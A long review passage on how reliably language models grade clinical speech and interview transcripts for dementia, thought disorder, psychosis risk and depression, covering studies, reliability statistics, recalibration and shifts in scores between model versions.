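The researchers trained a separate classifier to predict a diagnosis from the seven grades. It was right for 85% of the 48 people in the ADReSS test set with Claude's grades, 81% with GPT-4o's, 63% with Llama's and 58% with GPT-4o-mini's. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some older methods score higher, but their method also gives clinicians seven grades they can question.

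Automatic transcripts lowered this accuracy only slightly, to 84%, but they changed the grades. The gap between the groups shrank on four qualities, stayed the same on one and grew slightly on two. The controls' average grade got worse on all seven. For general thinking and perception it rose from 0.94 to 1.28, presumably because the speech recogniser's mistakes looked like the speaker's. A clinician who reads "1" as "mild impairment" cannot adjust for this shift the way a classifier trained on automatic transcripts can.

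Claude's grades also remain untested on milder patients. Xu and colleagues had a second set of recordings from Wisconsin, where the patients averaged 25.8 on the MMSE, but Llama was the only language model they could use on it under privacy rules. Llama's grades hardly differed between patients and controls. A simpler statistical model, trained to imitate Claude's grades, separated the two groups better, with gaps of 0.19 to 0.55. No repeat of the study with newer models seems to be available.

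### Did the clinicians agree with the explanations?

Eight speech-language pathologists read Claude's output for ten transcripts and rated their agreement with it at 3.99 out of 5 on average. But they also saw each speaker's diagnosis and MMSE score, and a reader who already knows that someone has Alzheimer's disease will find a list of impairments easier to believe. Agreement was highest, at 4.75, for a patient with an MMSE score of 8, whose impairment was obvious. It was lowest, at 3.25, for a patient who scored 22, the kind of patient for whom a clinician would most want a second opinion. The pathologists never graded the transcripts themselves, so the study cannot show how close Claude's grades were to independent human grades.

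According to their comments, Claude treated casual forms such as "outta" and "hafta" as signs of impairment, which worsened several grades at once. It was sometimes too lenient about causes and the order of events. It also marked speakers down under one heading for problems that belonged under another.

In *Advancing Alzheimer Disease Prediction With Large Language Model–Based Linguistic Feature Analysis* (2026), GPT-4 described each speaker's readability, fluency, detail and use of expected keywords, and a classifier then made the diagnosis. In a blinded test, two neurologists preferred these descriptions to an earlier method's explanations in 89 of 108 judgements. Blinding makes favouritism less likely. But the system had correctly classified all 54 cases in the test, so the result doesn't show how convincing its explanations are when the diagnosis is wrong.

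### Asking for a grade from 0 to 10

Xu and colleagues' prompt is long because it defines what to grade. Chlasta, Struzik and Wójcik (2025), in *Enhancing dementia and cognitive decline detection with large language models*, left much more to the model. They asked GPT-4o to evaluate a person's cognitive capabilities from transcripts of animal fluency, letter-P fluency and Cookie Theft descriptions. For each task, the model had to score several aspects, such as "Language Fluency" or "Repetition Errors", and give a summary grade from 0 (full mental capabilities) to 10 (heavy dementia) with a brief reason.

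The prompts contain no definitions, examples or descriptions of what a 3 or a 7 looks like. They also include a score for "Total Valid Words", which turns a count into a judgement, and they describe all three tasks as part of the MMSE, which includes none of them. It isn't clear whether a high score for an aspect such as "Content Accuracy" is good or bad, and the article describes 10 once as heavy dementia and once as the best score.

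Chlasta and colleagues combined these GPT-4o grades with measurements of the sound and trained models on data from 157 people for an international competition. The task was to sort 40 other people into dementia, mild cognitive impairment and neither. Their best entry scored 0.552 on F1, the competition's measure, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. The organisers' best baseline, which used only the sound, scored 0.550. In the researchers' own analysis, the grades supplied 13.5% of the entry's predictive power and the sound measurements 75.7%.

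Nobody compared the grades with a clinician's, so the weak result might come from the grades, the small sample or the difficulty of a three-way decision. The result also isn't comparable to GPT-4o's 81% in Xu and colleagues' study, which involved a two-way decision about people with more obvious differences.

### Scales for disordered thought do not all measure the same thing

Formal thought disorder is a breakdown in the form and flow of thinking, which clinicians infer from disorganised speech. Unlike a delusion, it concerns how ideas connect rather than what a person believes. When asked how they got to the clinic, someone with formal thought disorder might mention the bus, then its colour, then a fence their father once painted, and never return to the question. It is a core feature of psychosis but also occurs in other mental disorders. Its positive signs are unusual additions to speech,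 such as invented words or sudden changes of topic, and its negative signs are reductions, such as saying very little.

Clinicians grade these signs with many different scales. In *What is being measured by formal thought disorder scales?*, Sreeraj, Voppel and colleagues (2026) compared 15 of them, with 207 items. They identified 56 separate signs, of which none appeared in every scale and 11 appeared in only one. The average overlap between two scales was 0.24, calculated as the number of signs they share divided by the number of distinct signs in the two scales combined. Two scales with ten signs each would have about this much overlap (4/16, or 0.25) if they shared four signs.

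Some scales even use the same words for different things. According to Voppel, Ciampelli and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of conceptual overlap among formal thought disorder rating scales in psychosis*, "poverty of thought" can refer to any of the following:

- how much a person says, in the Thought, Language and Communication scale (TLC);
- how the person experiences their own thinking, in the Thought and Language Disorder scale (TALD);
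- how well the person keeps up a conversation, in the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale.

The scales also differ in their number of grades. According to *Schizophasia and Cognitive Impairment in Schizophrenia*, the TLC has one item for pressure of speech, which the TALD divides into two. A patient who speaks very little but doesn't feel short of thoughts could score high on one scale's version of "poverty of thought" and low on another's. A prompt that asks a model to rate the symptom without naming a scale doesn't specify which version to use.

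In the clearest direct test, the models and the human raters used the same written criteria. *Assessing dimensions of thought disorder with large language models* (Pugh, Chandler and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of 26 people with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder and 25 healthy people telling the story of Cinderella and explaining how to do laundry. Two experts who didn't know which speakers were patients rated the transcripts for coherence, content and tangentiality (drifting away from the question). The experts agreed closely, with intraclass correlations between 0.85 and 0.97, so people could apply the criteria consistently.

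Pugh and colleagues report that ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 compared favourably with the experts' ratings. They also found a trade-off between accuracy and consistency, which could be reduced by choosing settings carefully and combining several ratings. These models are now at least two years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the study on the same recordings with a current model.

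The experts' ratings of the two tasks correlated at only 0.17 to 0.64 with the patients' TLC scores, which came from a separate clinical interview. Even a model that matched the experts perfectly would therefore be limited in predicting those scores. A person can tell the Cinderella story fairly well and still become disorganised in a long conversation about their own life.

In *Prompt-based justification and scoring with large language models*, Francese and De Santis (2026) had a language model grade TALD items from 0 to 4 in psychiatric interviews with 33 people with schizophrenia. The abstract does not name the model. For detecting whether a sign was present, regardless of severity, the F1 score was above 0.80 on 26 of the 30 items.

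Some of that success was easy to achieve. Francese and De Santis warn that high scores for detecting rare signs, such as inventing words or choosing words for their sound, often came from patients who didn't have those signs. If only one patient in 33 invents words, a model that always answers "absent" is right 97% of the time but never detects the sign.

### Three interviews, ten models and 108 clinicians

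*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, July 2026) covers psychiatric symptoms more broadly. It used the AMDP system, a list of 100 symptoms that is common in German-speaking psychiatry. A trained actor played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia in three unscripted interviews of about half an hour each. Raters marked each symptom as "absent", "present" or "not assessable". Three senior psychiatrists, all AMDP trainers, watched each video and agreed on the reference answers.

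The 108 clinicians came from three German hospitals. Most were trainees, with a median of three years in psychiatry, and each rated one to three videos. The ten models received only transcripts, which the researchers had corrected by hand. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best. Both matched the reference for 72% of the answers when they were given the AMDP definitions and each answer was decided by majority vote over three runs. The clinicians averaged 68%, and the other eight models ranged from 49% to 70%.

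| Interview | GPT-5.1 | Clinicians, average | Clinicians, range | GPT-5.1 without symptoms that must be seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.36–0.89 | 0.85 |
| Mania | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.37–0.83 | 0.81 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.36–0.79 | 0.66 |

None of GPT-5.1's advantages over the average clinician was significant after correction for multiple testing. Lenz and colleagues also note that they chose the best of many combinations of model and settings on the same three interviews, which inflates the result. The definitions did not help every model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 67% to 62% with them.

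The comparison also changes if the clinicians' ratings are decided by majority vote, as GPT-5.1's were. Across the 300 ratings, Lenz and colleagues counted 69 errors in the clinicians' most common answers and 84 in GPT-5.1's, so the clinicians as a group were right 77% of the time and the model 72%.

### Symptoms that must be seen

A transcript doesn't show whether a patient's face is expressionless or whether they keep getting up from the chair. Nine of the 100 AMDP items depend on this kind of observation, for a total of 27 ratings across the three interviews. GPT-5.1 marked 17 of the 27 "not assessable", and in the schizophrenia interview it got none of the nine right. The clinicians, who had the video, chose "not assessable" for such symptoms only 3.9% of the time.

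The benchmark counts these answers as errors when the experts could see the symptom, but they are often justified when the model has only a transcript. They also show a clinician which items still need attention, whereas a guess of "absent" would look like a finding.

GPT-5.1 was also more cautious about the other 91 symptoms, rating 19.4% of them not assessable, compared with 11.4% for the clinicians' most common answer. In 28 of its 84 errors across all the symptoms, it rated a symptom not assessable when the experts had concluded it was absent. The clinicians more often made the opposite mistake. In 44 of their 69 errors, they chose "absent" or "present" when the experts thought the interview didn't provide enough information.

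However, GPT-5.1 was not always this cautious. In 33 of the counted errors, it answered "absent" or "present" when the experts had chosen "not assessable". A clinic therefore couldn't rely on it to identify missing evidence every time.

Missing video explains only part of the difficulty with schizophrenia. Excluding the nine observed symptoms raised GPT-5.1's accuracy in that interview only from 60% to 66%, and the clinicians also did worst there. Because each condition had only one interview, the rest of the difficulty could come from the illness, the actor's performance or the interviewer's questions.

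### A simulated second opinion

Because the model and the clinicians made different mistakes, Lenz and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.1 could settle disagreements. They formed 2,091 pairs of clinicians who had rated the same video. The pairs disagreed on 35.5% of the ratings. For these ratings, the researchers compared three ways of choosing a final answer, and the table shows how often each was correct.

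| Interview | One of the two answers at random | A board-certified clinician's answer | GPT-5.1's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Mania | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

Random choice is a weak baseline. When two people disagree, at most one of them is right, so a random pick between them is right at most half the time on average. Board-certified clinicians are a fairer comparison, but only eight or nine rated the depression and mania videos, and only three rated the schizophrenia video.

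The simulation also replaced the disputed answer automatically, without a clinician reading GPT-5.1's reasons or deciding whether to accept them. It didn't use the model when a pair agreed on a wrong answer. The results make a trial with real clinicians worthwhile but don't predict its outcome. Lenz and colleagues say the same and also call for tests on real patients.

### Severity scores from real interviews

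*Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (Chen, Horga and Escola, 2025) used real interviews with 409 people at high risk of schizophrenia. Clinicians had graded them on the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale, which rates 24 symptoms from 1 (absent) to 7. The researchers gave o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025, the scale's instructions and transcripts of separate interviews with the same people. Some followed a set of questions about psychotic symptoms, and others were open conversations.

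In the structured interviews, the model's score for half of the symptoms was within one point of the clinician's in at least 84% of cases. Chen and colleagues compare this with 83% between human raters in a 1993 study. But the patients' average total was only 38 out of 168, so most of their symptoms were absent or very mild. For a patient with that total, a scorer who gave every symptom a 2 without reading the interview would be within one point on at least 20 of the 24 symptoms, or 83%.

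The other figures are less favorable. The total scores correlated at 0.58 with the clinicians'. The reported intraclass correlation of 0.73 is higher because it applies to the average of the two sets of scores. For a single score, the equivalent is 0.73 / (2 − 0.73), or about 0.57. The 1993 study found an intraclass correlation of 0.70 between human raters but didn't report which version it used, so the comparison is uncertain.

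The model did much worse on open conversations. The average predicted total was 28 instead of 38, and the correlation fell to 0.39. If nobody asks about voices, a patient may not mention them, and the model tends to score the symptom as absent. Yet the share of scores within one point rose to 88%, which again shows how easy that measure is to satisfy.

The results for individual symptoms fit the pattern in the AMDP study. O3-mini was better at rating symptoms that patients report than those an interviewer must observe. In the structured interviews, it also overestimated conceptual disorganisation, the item closest to formal thought disorder. Chen and colleagues don't explain why, but one possible reason is that spontaneous speech is full of false starts and unfinished sentences, which look stranger in writing than they sound.

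Past scores mattered more than past interviews. For 153 people with at least two visits, repeating the previous total gave a typical error of 7.19 points. O3-mini did worse than this with only transcripts, but its error fell to 6.32 when it also had the previous transcript and its score. Chen and colleagues add that small changes in the prompt could strongly affect the scores.

Bowthorpe (2026), in *AI could speed up psychosis assessment process, says study*, reports that researchers at Oxford and King's College London ran 11 language models on interview transcripts, and that some identified people at risk of psychosis with around 80% accuracy.

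### Patients in the right order with the wrong scores

Depression and anxiety scales show most clearly why a high correlation is not enough. In *ADAPTS*, Vail, Cicconet and colleagues (2026), who work for the company Deliberate Solutions, divided the rating among many copies of a model. Each copy searched the whole transcript for evidence of a single symptom, wrote a justification with quotations and then gave a score. The researchers left out slowed movement, agitation and anxious behaviour during the interview because a transcript can't show them reliably.

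One study tested five models on 204 interviews from two groups of patients. On the Hamilton depression scale, the models' scores correlated with human scores at 0.80 to 0.85, but their average errors were 3.2 to 4.4 points. The models mostly ranked patients correctly but used different thresholds from the human raters for each level of severity. For example, they tended to overrate insomnia and anxiety. On the anxiety scale, Llama 4 Scout's scores correlated with human scores at 0.62 but were wrong by 16.6 points on average, whereas Gemini 3 Pro's average error was 2.2 points.

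A clinic could try to correct such an error by subtracting a fixed number of points, but the right number may differ between patient groups. Gemini's average error on the depression scale was 2.2 points among patients from eating disorder clinics and 4.9 among participants in a depression study.

Vail and colleagues also added experts' conventions to the prompts, such as not counting insomnia that has an obvious outside cause. With these conventions, the open model GPT-OSS improved and had the best absolute agreement, an intraclass correlation of 0.844. DeepSeek R1's absolute agreement stayed at 0.774, and its average error grew slightly. The abstract reports an absolute agreement of 0.877, but in the full results that figure is DeepSeek R1's ordinary correlation, which ignores constant errors.

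A senior expert who had not seen the earlier scores re-rated the recordings of the interviews where the system and the original human raters differed most. The system's total error against this expert was 22 points, close to the original raters' 26. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) is about how far such scores depend on the rater.

### What a transcript leaves out

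A patient asked about his mood might look at the floor for six seconds, then say "fine" in a flat voice. An ordinary transcript would record only the word "fine", so a model reading it would have no reason to suspect depression.

Sreeraj and colleagues list 56 signs of thought disorder. Several depend on sound or behaviour, including flat or odd tone, rapid speech, slow responses and odd behaviour. Ten others are private experiences, such as thoughts that seem to fade, which appear in a transcript only if the patient talks about them.

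People also rate thought disorder from transcripts, so transcripts can be useful. *The functional relevance of a short assessment of formal thought disorder* (Bambini, 2026) describes a study of 666 people, which rated eight features from three to five minutes of transcribed speech. But a scale that works on transcripts may leave out signs that can only be detected by hearing or seeing the person. Models that accept sound and video might detect some of these signs. Lenz and colleagues doubt that such models can yet interpret body language well enough, but they did not test one.

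Pauses are easier to preserve in a transcript, because software can mark them in the text. Xu and colleagues marked silences of one to three seconds as short, three to five as medium and anything longer as long. They didn't mark pauses of less than a second. The pause timings in the automatic transcripts came from WhisperX, which Mirheidari and colleagues found too inaccurate for pauses between single words. Xu and colleagues didn't run the models without the pause marks, so it's unclear whether Claude used them.

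The only controlled test of this question involved language learners, not patients. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, Uehara (2026) asked DeepSeek-chat to grade the fluency of 130 people speaking English as a second language and compared its grades with the average from about 80 trained raters. Uehara kept the words the same and changed only the description of the pauses.

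- With a summary of the pauses, such as their number and average length, the model's grades had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the human grades.
- With each pause written at its exact place in the text, the figure was 0.71.
- Instructions to give more weight to pauses in the middle of a clause and before rare words brought no reliable improvement over that.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the first two versions runs from −0.15 to +0.08, so exact positions might help slightly or do some harm. Because all three versions contained some information about pauses, the experiment can't show how the model would do with none. The result may also not carry over to patients, because a learner often stops to look for a foreign word, while a patient may have lost track of what they were saying or be listening to a hallucinated voice.

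Uehara got better results by measuring timing separately. A formula based mainly on pauses and speaking speed, with no language model, reached 0.76 alone and 0.82 when combined with DeepSeek's grade. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) applies a similar idea to thought disorder, combining measurements of pauses with a separate measure of semantic coherence.

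## Whether a consistent score is a dependable one

Suppose a clinic has two models score the same depression interview three times each. The first gives a total of 14 every time, and the second always gives 7. Both models are consistent, but with a cut-off of 10, only the first would flag the patient.

The word "reliable" can describe at least four properties, and a score can have one without the others.

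- Rerun agreement: the same model gives the same transcript the same score when it reads it again with the same prompt.
- Agreement between raters: different people, or different models, give the same transcript the same score.
- Stability over time: a patient whose condition hasn't changed scores the same on two different days.
- Dependability across configurations: the score stays the same when someone replaces the model, rewords the prompt or changes the answer format.

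Agreement between repeated runs is the easiest kind to measure because it needs no new patients or raters, but the result depends on which statistic is used. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, several models scored clinical summaries five times. Every model's intraclass correlation was at least 0.88, but Fleiss' kappa, which counts exact matches and corrects for chance, ranged from 0.32 to 1.00. The two statistics can differ this much because a model can keep cases in much the same order while changing many of its exact scores.

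Stability over time is harder to measure because patients may change between visits, as some probably did in Xu and colleagues' study. The same problem affects human raters. In the 1993 study that Chen and colleagues used as their benchmark, the same rater's scores over time correlated at only 0.62. Comparing that figure with a model's agreement across reruns would be unfair, because a transcript doesn't change between runs.

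### Three people against three runs of one model

Kleiman makes a similarly unequal comparison in the Cookie Theft study. The three human raters had an intraclass correlation of 0.347, while the models' ranged from 0.889 (GPT-4 Turbo) to 0.961 (Llama 3 70B), and Kleiman concluded that the models were significantly more reliable. The human figure measures agreement among three people, whereas each model's figure measures agreement among three runs of that model with the same prompt. A fair test would have one person score the transcripts three times, or measure how well the five models agree with one another, but Kleiman reports neither.

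These figures, like the 0.73 that Chen and colleagues reported, apply to averaged ratings. For a single rating, they correspond to about 0.15 for the humans and 0.73 to 0.89 for the models. The human figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.30 to 0.69, because there were only 25 transcripts.

A coefficient of 0.347 normally indicates poor agreement, yet these raters gave the correct answer about 95% of the time. The likely explanation is that Kleiman calculated the coefficient from the number of errors on each transcript, the study's main outcome, rather than from the number of content units each speaker mentioned. Kleiman doesn't state this outright, but the published averages and spreads of the raters' errors, combined with the reported test statistic, reproduce 0.347 almost exactly. If the coefficient came from the total scores, the speakers' totals would have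 a standard deviation of less than one content unit out of 22, which is implausible for a group in which about half the people had dementia.

An invented example shows why this matters. Three raters score four descriptions, and each rater misses one detail.

| Details actually mentioned | Totals from raters A, B and C | Errors by raters A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5, 6, 6 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 10 | 10, 9, 10 | 0, 1, 0 |
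| 14 | 14, 14, 13 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 18 | 18, 18, 18 | 0, 0, 0 |

For a single rating, the intraclass correlation is 0.99 for the totals and −0.5 for the errors. The raters agree almost perfectly on the totals, but they make their few errors on different transcripts. The coefficient compares the differences between transcripts with the differences between raters, so it can be very low when the transcripts vary little. This happened in *Same child, different risk*, where seven models rated six topics three times each. DeepSeek had the lowest coefficient, −0.400, because its scores were nearly uniform.

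When the coefficient measures errors, a high value means that the model makes a similar number of mistakes on the same transcripts in every run. Llama 3, which had the highest value, made five errors on the overflowing sink and six on the tipping stool in each of its three runs.

Other research suggests that people can score picture descriptions consistently. In *Spoken discourse in episodic autobiographical and verbal short-term memory in Chinese people with dementia*, a second examiner rescored 15 picture descriptions and 10 personal stories. Most of the intraclass correlations were good to excellent.

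*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer comparison, although its raters judged chatbots, not patients. Clinicians and four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the safety of chatbots' replies in 90 simulated conversations, many with users at risk of suicide. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, reruns of the same model agreed at 0.92 to 0.98. Different models agreed with each other at 0.78, and clinicians agreed with each other at 0.77.

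### How much of a score comes from the patient

Generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, puts these sources of disagreement into one calculation. Its basic formula is

dependability = person variance / (person variance + error variance)

Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. Some of it, called person variance, comes from stable differences between patients, whichever acceptable rater scores them. The rest is error variance, from sources such as a model that scores harshly or an unusual prompt. Dependability is person variance as a share of the total, so it is 1 if scores depend only on the patient and 0.5 if half the variance comes from other sources.

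In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) works through an example with simulated scores for 120 language learners. The table groups the sources of variance.

| Why scores differ | Variance |
|---|---|
| Some learners are better than others | 1.089 |
| Models and prompts rank the learners differently | 0.278 |
| Some models and prompts are harsher than others | 0.139 |
| Scores vary between reruns | 0.108 |

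A researcher who only reruns one configuration can't separate the first two rows, because that configuration repeats its own ranking each time. Its harshness is also the same in every run, so it goes unnoticed. The researcher therefore calculates (1.089 + 0.278) / (1.089 + 0.278 + 0.108), or 0.93. When every source of error is counted, dependability is 1.089 / 1.614, or 0.67.

Some research only needs to rank people, so the scorer's harshness doesn't matter. The generalizability coefficient leaves harshness out and is 0.74 here. Screening compares each score with a fixed cut-off, so it needs the stricter measure, which includes harshness.

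By the same calculation, averaging five runs of one configuration raises dependability from 0.67 to 0.71, because it reduces only the error variance in the last row. Averaging four ratings, from two models with two prompts each, raises it to 0.84.

### 880 ways to rate the same interview

Baihan Lin applied this method to real interviews in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*. The 189 participants had filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that asks how often eight symptoms of depression occurred over the past two weeks. Totals run from 0 to 24, and 10 or more is a positive screen. Each participant then talked to an animated interviewer controlled by a person in another room. Lin asked 11 open models with 1 to 21 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to estimate the PHQ-8 from the transcripts.

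The other choices were ones that any clinic might face:

- five sets of instructions, such as completing the questionnaire for the participant or rating as a psychiatrist;
- the whole conversation, or only the participant's words;
- eight ways of obtaining a score, which varied the answer format, whether the model rated each symptom or only the total, and how its answer became a number.

There were 880 configurations (11 × 5 × 2 × 8), and no participant received the same result from all of them. One person with a PHQ-8 score of 5, well below the cut-off, screened positive in half of the configurations. Among the 540 configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70, two chosen at random gave different results for an average of 40% of participants.

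Lin analysed the variance in the 330 configurations that added up symptom ratings in the same way.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of model | 30.0% |
| Answer format affecting some models more than others | 15.8% |
| Stable differences between participants | 10.5% |
| Models scoring particular participants differently | 8.1% |
| Everything else | 35.6% |

The participants' share is person variance divided by total variance, which is also the dependability of a single configuration. Lin rounds it to 0.11. A second set of 86 interviews gave similar results, with the model accounting for 26.2% of the variance and the participants for 13.0%. In those interviews, the animated interviewer worked without a human operator, and a speech recogniser produced the transcripts.

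These shares depend on which configurations the study includes. The smallest Llama model had a typical AUC of 0.61 and usually flagged 99% of participants, so no sensible clinic would use it. But weak models don't explain the whole result. When Lin left out each developer's models in turn, model choice still explained at least 1.9 times as much variance as the participants did. Even the 44 configurations with ordinary instructions and numerical answers gave conflicting results for 31% of participants.

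Strict selection reduced disagreement more, to 12% among the 75 configurations whose AUC, sensitivity and specificity were all at least 0.70. A clinic can make that selection only if it already has questionnaire results for some of its patients.

### The same AUC, with 24 or 80 people flagged

Two of Lin's models had almost the same AUC in their typical configurations. The table shows the expected results for 100 people like those in the study, 30 of whom screen positive on the questionnaire.

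| Result | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Correctly flagged | 16 | 29 |
| Flagged unnecessarily | 8 | 51 |
| Positive screens missed | 14 | 1 |

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether a model over-rates everyone. Lin found that, near the middle of the range, each extra point of average over-rating raised the number of people flagged by about 13 per 100.

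Overall accuracy can hide the same problem. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026), the Oxford and King's College London study that Bowthorpe reported on, tested open models on interviews with 373 people. Phi-3 Medium was right 62% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B 65%. But Phi-3 Medium detected 55% of the people at risk and cleared 74% of the others, while Llama detected everyone at risk and cleared only 5% of the others.

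### Changing the answer letters or the software

In one of Lin's answer formats, A meant "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day". When Lin reversed the letters and changed nothing else, the share of people flagged shifted by a median of 21 percentage points across the models, and by as much as 85. Presumably some models are biased towards certain letters, whatever they stand for. Numeric answers worked better, with a median AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for letters and 0.66 for reversed letters.

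Lin also ran Qwen2.5 7B with different software and in a compressed form that stores the model's parameters less precisely. This changed a median of 21% of decisions, and 35% in the worst configuration. Because both changes were made at once, their effects can't be separated. A clinic that moved its model to a cheaper computer might make both changes without considering the result a new test.

Common consistency checks would not reliably reveal these problems. For example, researchers often check whether a person's eight symptom ratings fit together. The ratings usually did, but how well they fit together had almost no relation to AUC (a correlation of 0.02). Agreement between reruns was more useful, with a correlation of 0.76 with AUC, so a configuration whose scores change a lot between runs probably ranks people badly. But a good ranking doesn't show whether the configuration will flag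 24 people or 80.

### Resetting the cut-off with 40 patients

Much of the disagreement came from differences in harshness, which a clinic can correct if it knows the right answer for some patients. Lin took 40 participants with known PHQ-8 scores and reset each configuration's cut-off so that the number it flagged was as close as possible to the number who had screened positive on the questionnaire. Lin then applied the new cut-offs to everyone else and repeated the procedure with 200 random selections of 40 participants.

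| Measure | Original cut-off | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 189 interviews | 61% | 75% |
| Accuracy, 86 new interviews | 59% | 75% |
| Disagreement between configurations, 189 interviews | 40% | 20% |
| Disagreement between configurations, 86 new interviews | 40% | 21% |

An accuracy of 75% is only slightly better than flagging nobody, which would be right about 70% of the time because about 70% of the 189 participants screened negative. The recalibrated configurations typically found only 56% of the positive screens. Lin also tried cut-offs that found at least 80% of the positive screens among the 40 participants. In the remaining participants, these cut-offs found 78% of the positives, but accuracy fell to 68% and disagreement rose to 27%.

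Moving a cut-off cannot change the order in which a model ranks people. To measure this limit, Lin had each configuration flag the same number of participants. Two configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70 still differed on 30% of the people they flagged. If each flags 30 people out of 100, 9 people on each list are missing from the other, so 18 people get a different decision. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains more generally that if a new model weighs the evidence differently, two people with the same old score can get different new scores, so no conversion table can turn old scores into new ones.

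A correction may also fail in a new setting. Lin calculated how much each configuration over-rated people in the first set of interviews and subtracted that amount in the second. The typical configuration then flagged 23% of people, although 34% had screened positive. Cut-offs carried over from the first set came closer, flagging 37%. Lin added these analyses after seeing the main results, so a study planned to test them still needs to confirm them.

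### Averaging and abstaining

Averaging across all 11 models, five instructions, three answer formats and both versions of the transcript raised dependability from 0.11 to 0.55. The generalizability coefficient, which ignores differences in harshness, reached 0.85. The averaged scores therefore ranked people fairly consistently, but how high they were still depended on which models were included. When the recalibrated configurations voted on each participant, the majority was right 78% of the time, only three percentage points more than a single configuration.

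Averaging can't remove mistakes that the models share. If their errors have an average correlation of r, then k models provide about as much independent evidence as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

models with unrelated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average error correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were unrelated. The ten open models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth about 3.5, even when they agreed unanimously. Lin's configurations also shared errors. When each could flag the same number of people, they disagreed with the questionnaire about 24% of participants but with each other about only 18%.

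The system can also abstain when the configurations disagree and leave the decision to a clinician. Lin tested this on the 149 participants who remained after 40 were used for recalibration. When at least 80% of configurations had to agree, the system decided an average of 106 cases, with 86% accuracy, and left 43 for review. Much of the gain in accuracy came from setting aside difficult cases, since a single configuration was 83% accurate on the same 106.

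About 21 of the 43 people the rule sent to a clinician had screened positive. But another 24 positive screens were among the cases the system decided itself, and it missed 44% of them, about 11 people. Because most configurations agreed on those cases, nothing would have prompted a clinician to look again.

### Do the strongest models have the same problem?

Lin used small models because the licences for the recordings required all processing to stay on local computers. The study also took the probability that each model assigned to each possible answer, without letting the model reason first. Larger models ranked people better but were no better at setting the level of the scores. Zhu and colleagues' two largest models, with 70 and 80 billion parameters, correctly identified fewer than 60% of the people who were not at risk. Nobody appears to have repeated Lin's full experiment with the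 strongest current models, so the evidence about them comes mostly from other tasks.

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, tested twenty models released between February and November 2026 on papers submitted to a scientific conference. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share rated acceptable was 52 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 5.5 than for Claude Opus 4.6. Even when the models were told that about 30% of papers are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of a smaller sample and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

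The two versions also ranked papers differently. Their rankings of 57 papers correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for reruns of the same version on a smaller set. Recalibration could correct the difference in harshness but not in ranking.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found a similar pattern when 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, marked Brazilian school essays. Each model's marks correlated with human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Recalibrating against human-marked essays removed the overall offset but not the disagreements about particular essays. Averaging repeated runs made a model's marks steadier but no more accurate.

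Stronger models may be less sensitive to arbitrary details such as the order in which answers are presented. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 models choose the better of two answers, then swapped the order and had them choose again. An unbiased model would choose the first answer half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of that, while the small model Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 points, even though its agreement across repeated runs was above 0.95. But GPT-5.4, also a leading model at the time, was off by 8 points.

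Kishore accepts that a clinic that always uses the same model can ignore differences between models, provided it claims only to report the score that model would give. In the simulated data, treating a panel of three models as fixed raised its dependability from 0.90 to 0.96. But the clinic could not assume that its scores matched those of a clinic using a different model, and it would have to recheck its cut-off whenever the provider replaced the model. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026, so a patient who returned after a year could easily be scored by a different model.

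## Predicting a diagnosis from speech, and why reported accuracy can mislead

Studies in which a system predicts a diagnosis directly from speech usually report how often the prediction was right. A clinic needs to know three separate things.

- Construct validity: whether the result reflects what it is supposed to measure, such as memory or language.
- Diagnostic accuracy: how well the result agrees with the reference standard, usually a specialist's diagnosis.
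- Usefulness in practice: whether the method improves anything for patients, such as how early they get a diagnosis.

A test can be valid, accurate or useful to patients without being all three. A correct count of the animals a person names measures word-finding, but it only roughly separates healthy people from those with early decline. A classifier that recognised the hum of the room where a hospital records its patients could be very accurate in that hospital without measuring anything about the patients. A valid, accurate telephone test would achieve little if the people it flagged never saw a doctor.

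### ChatGPT and Bard in 2023

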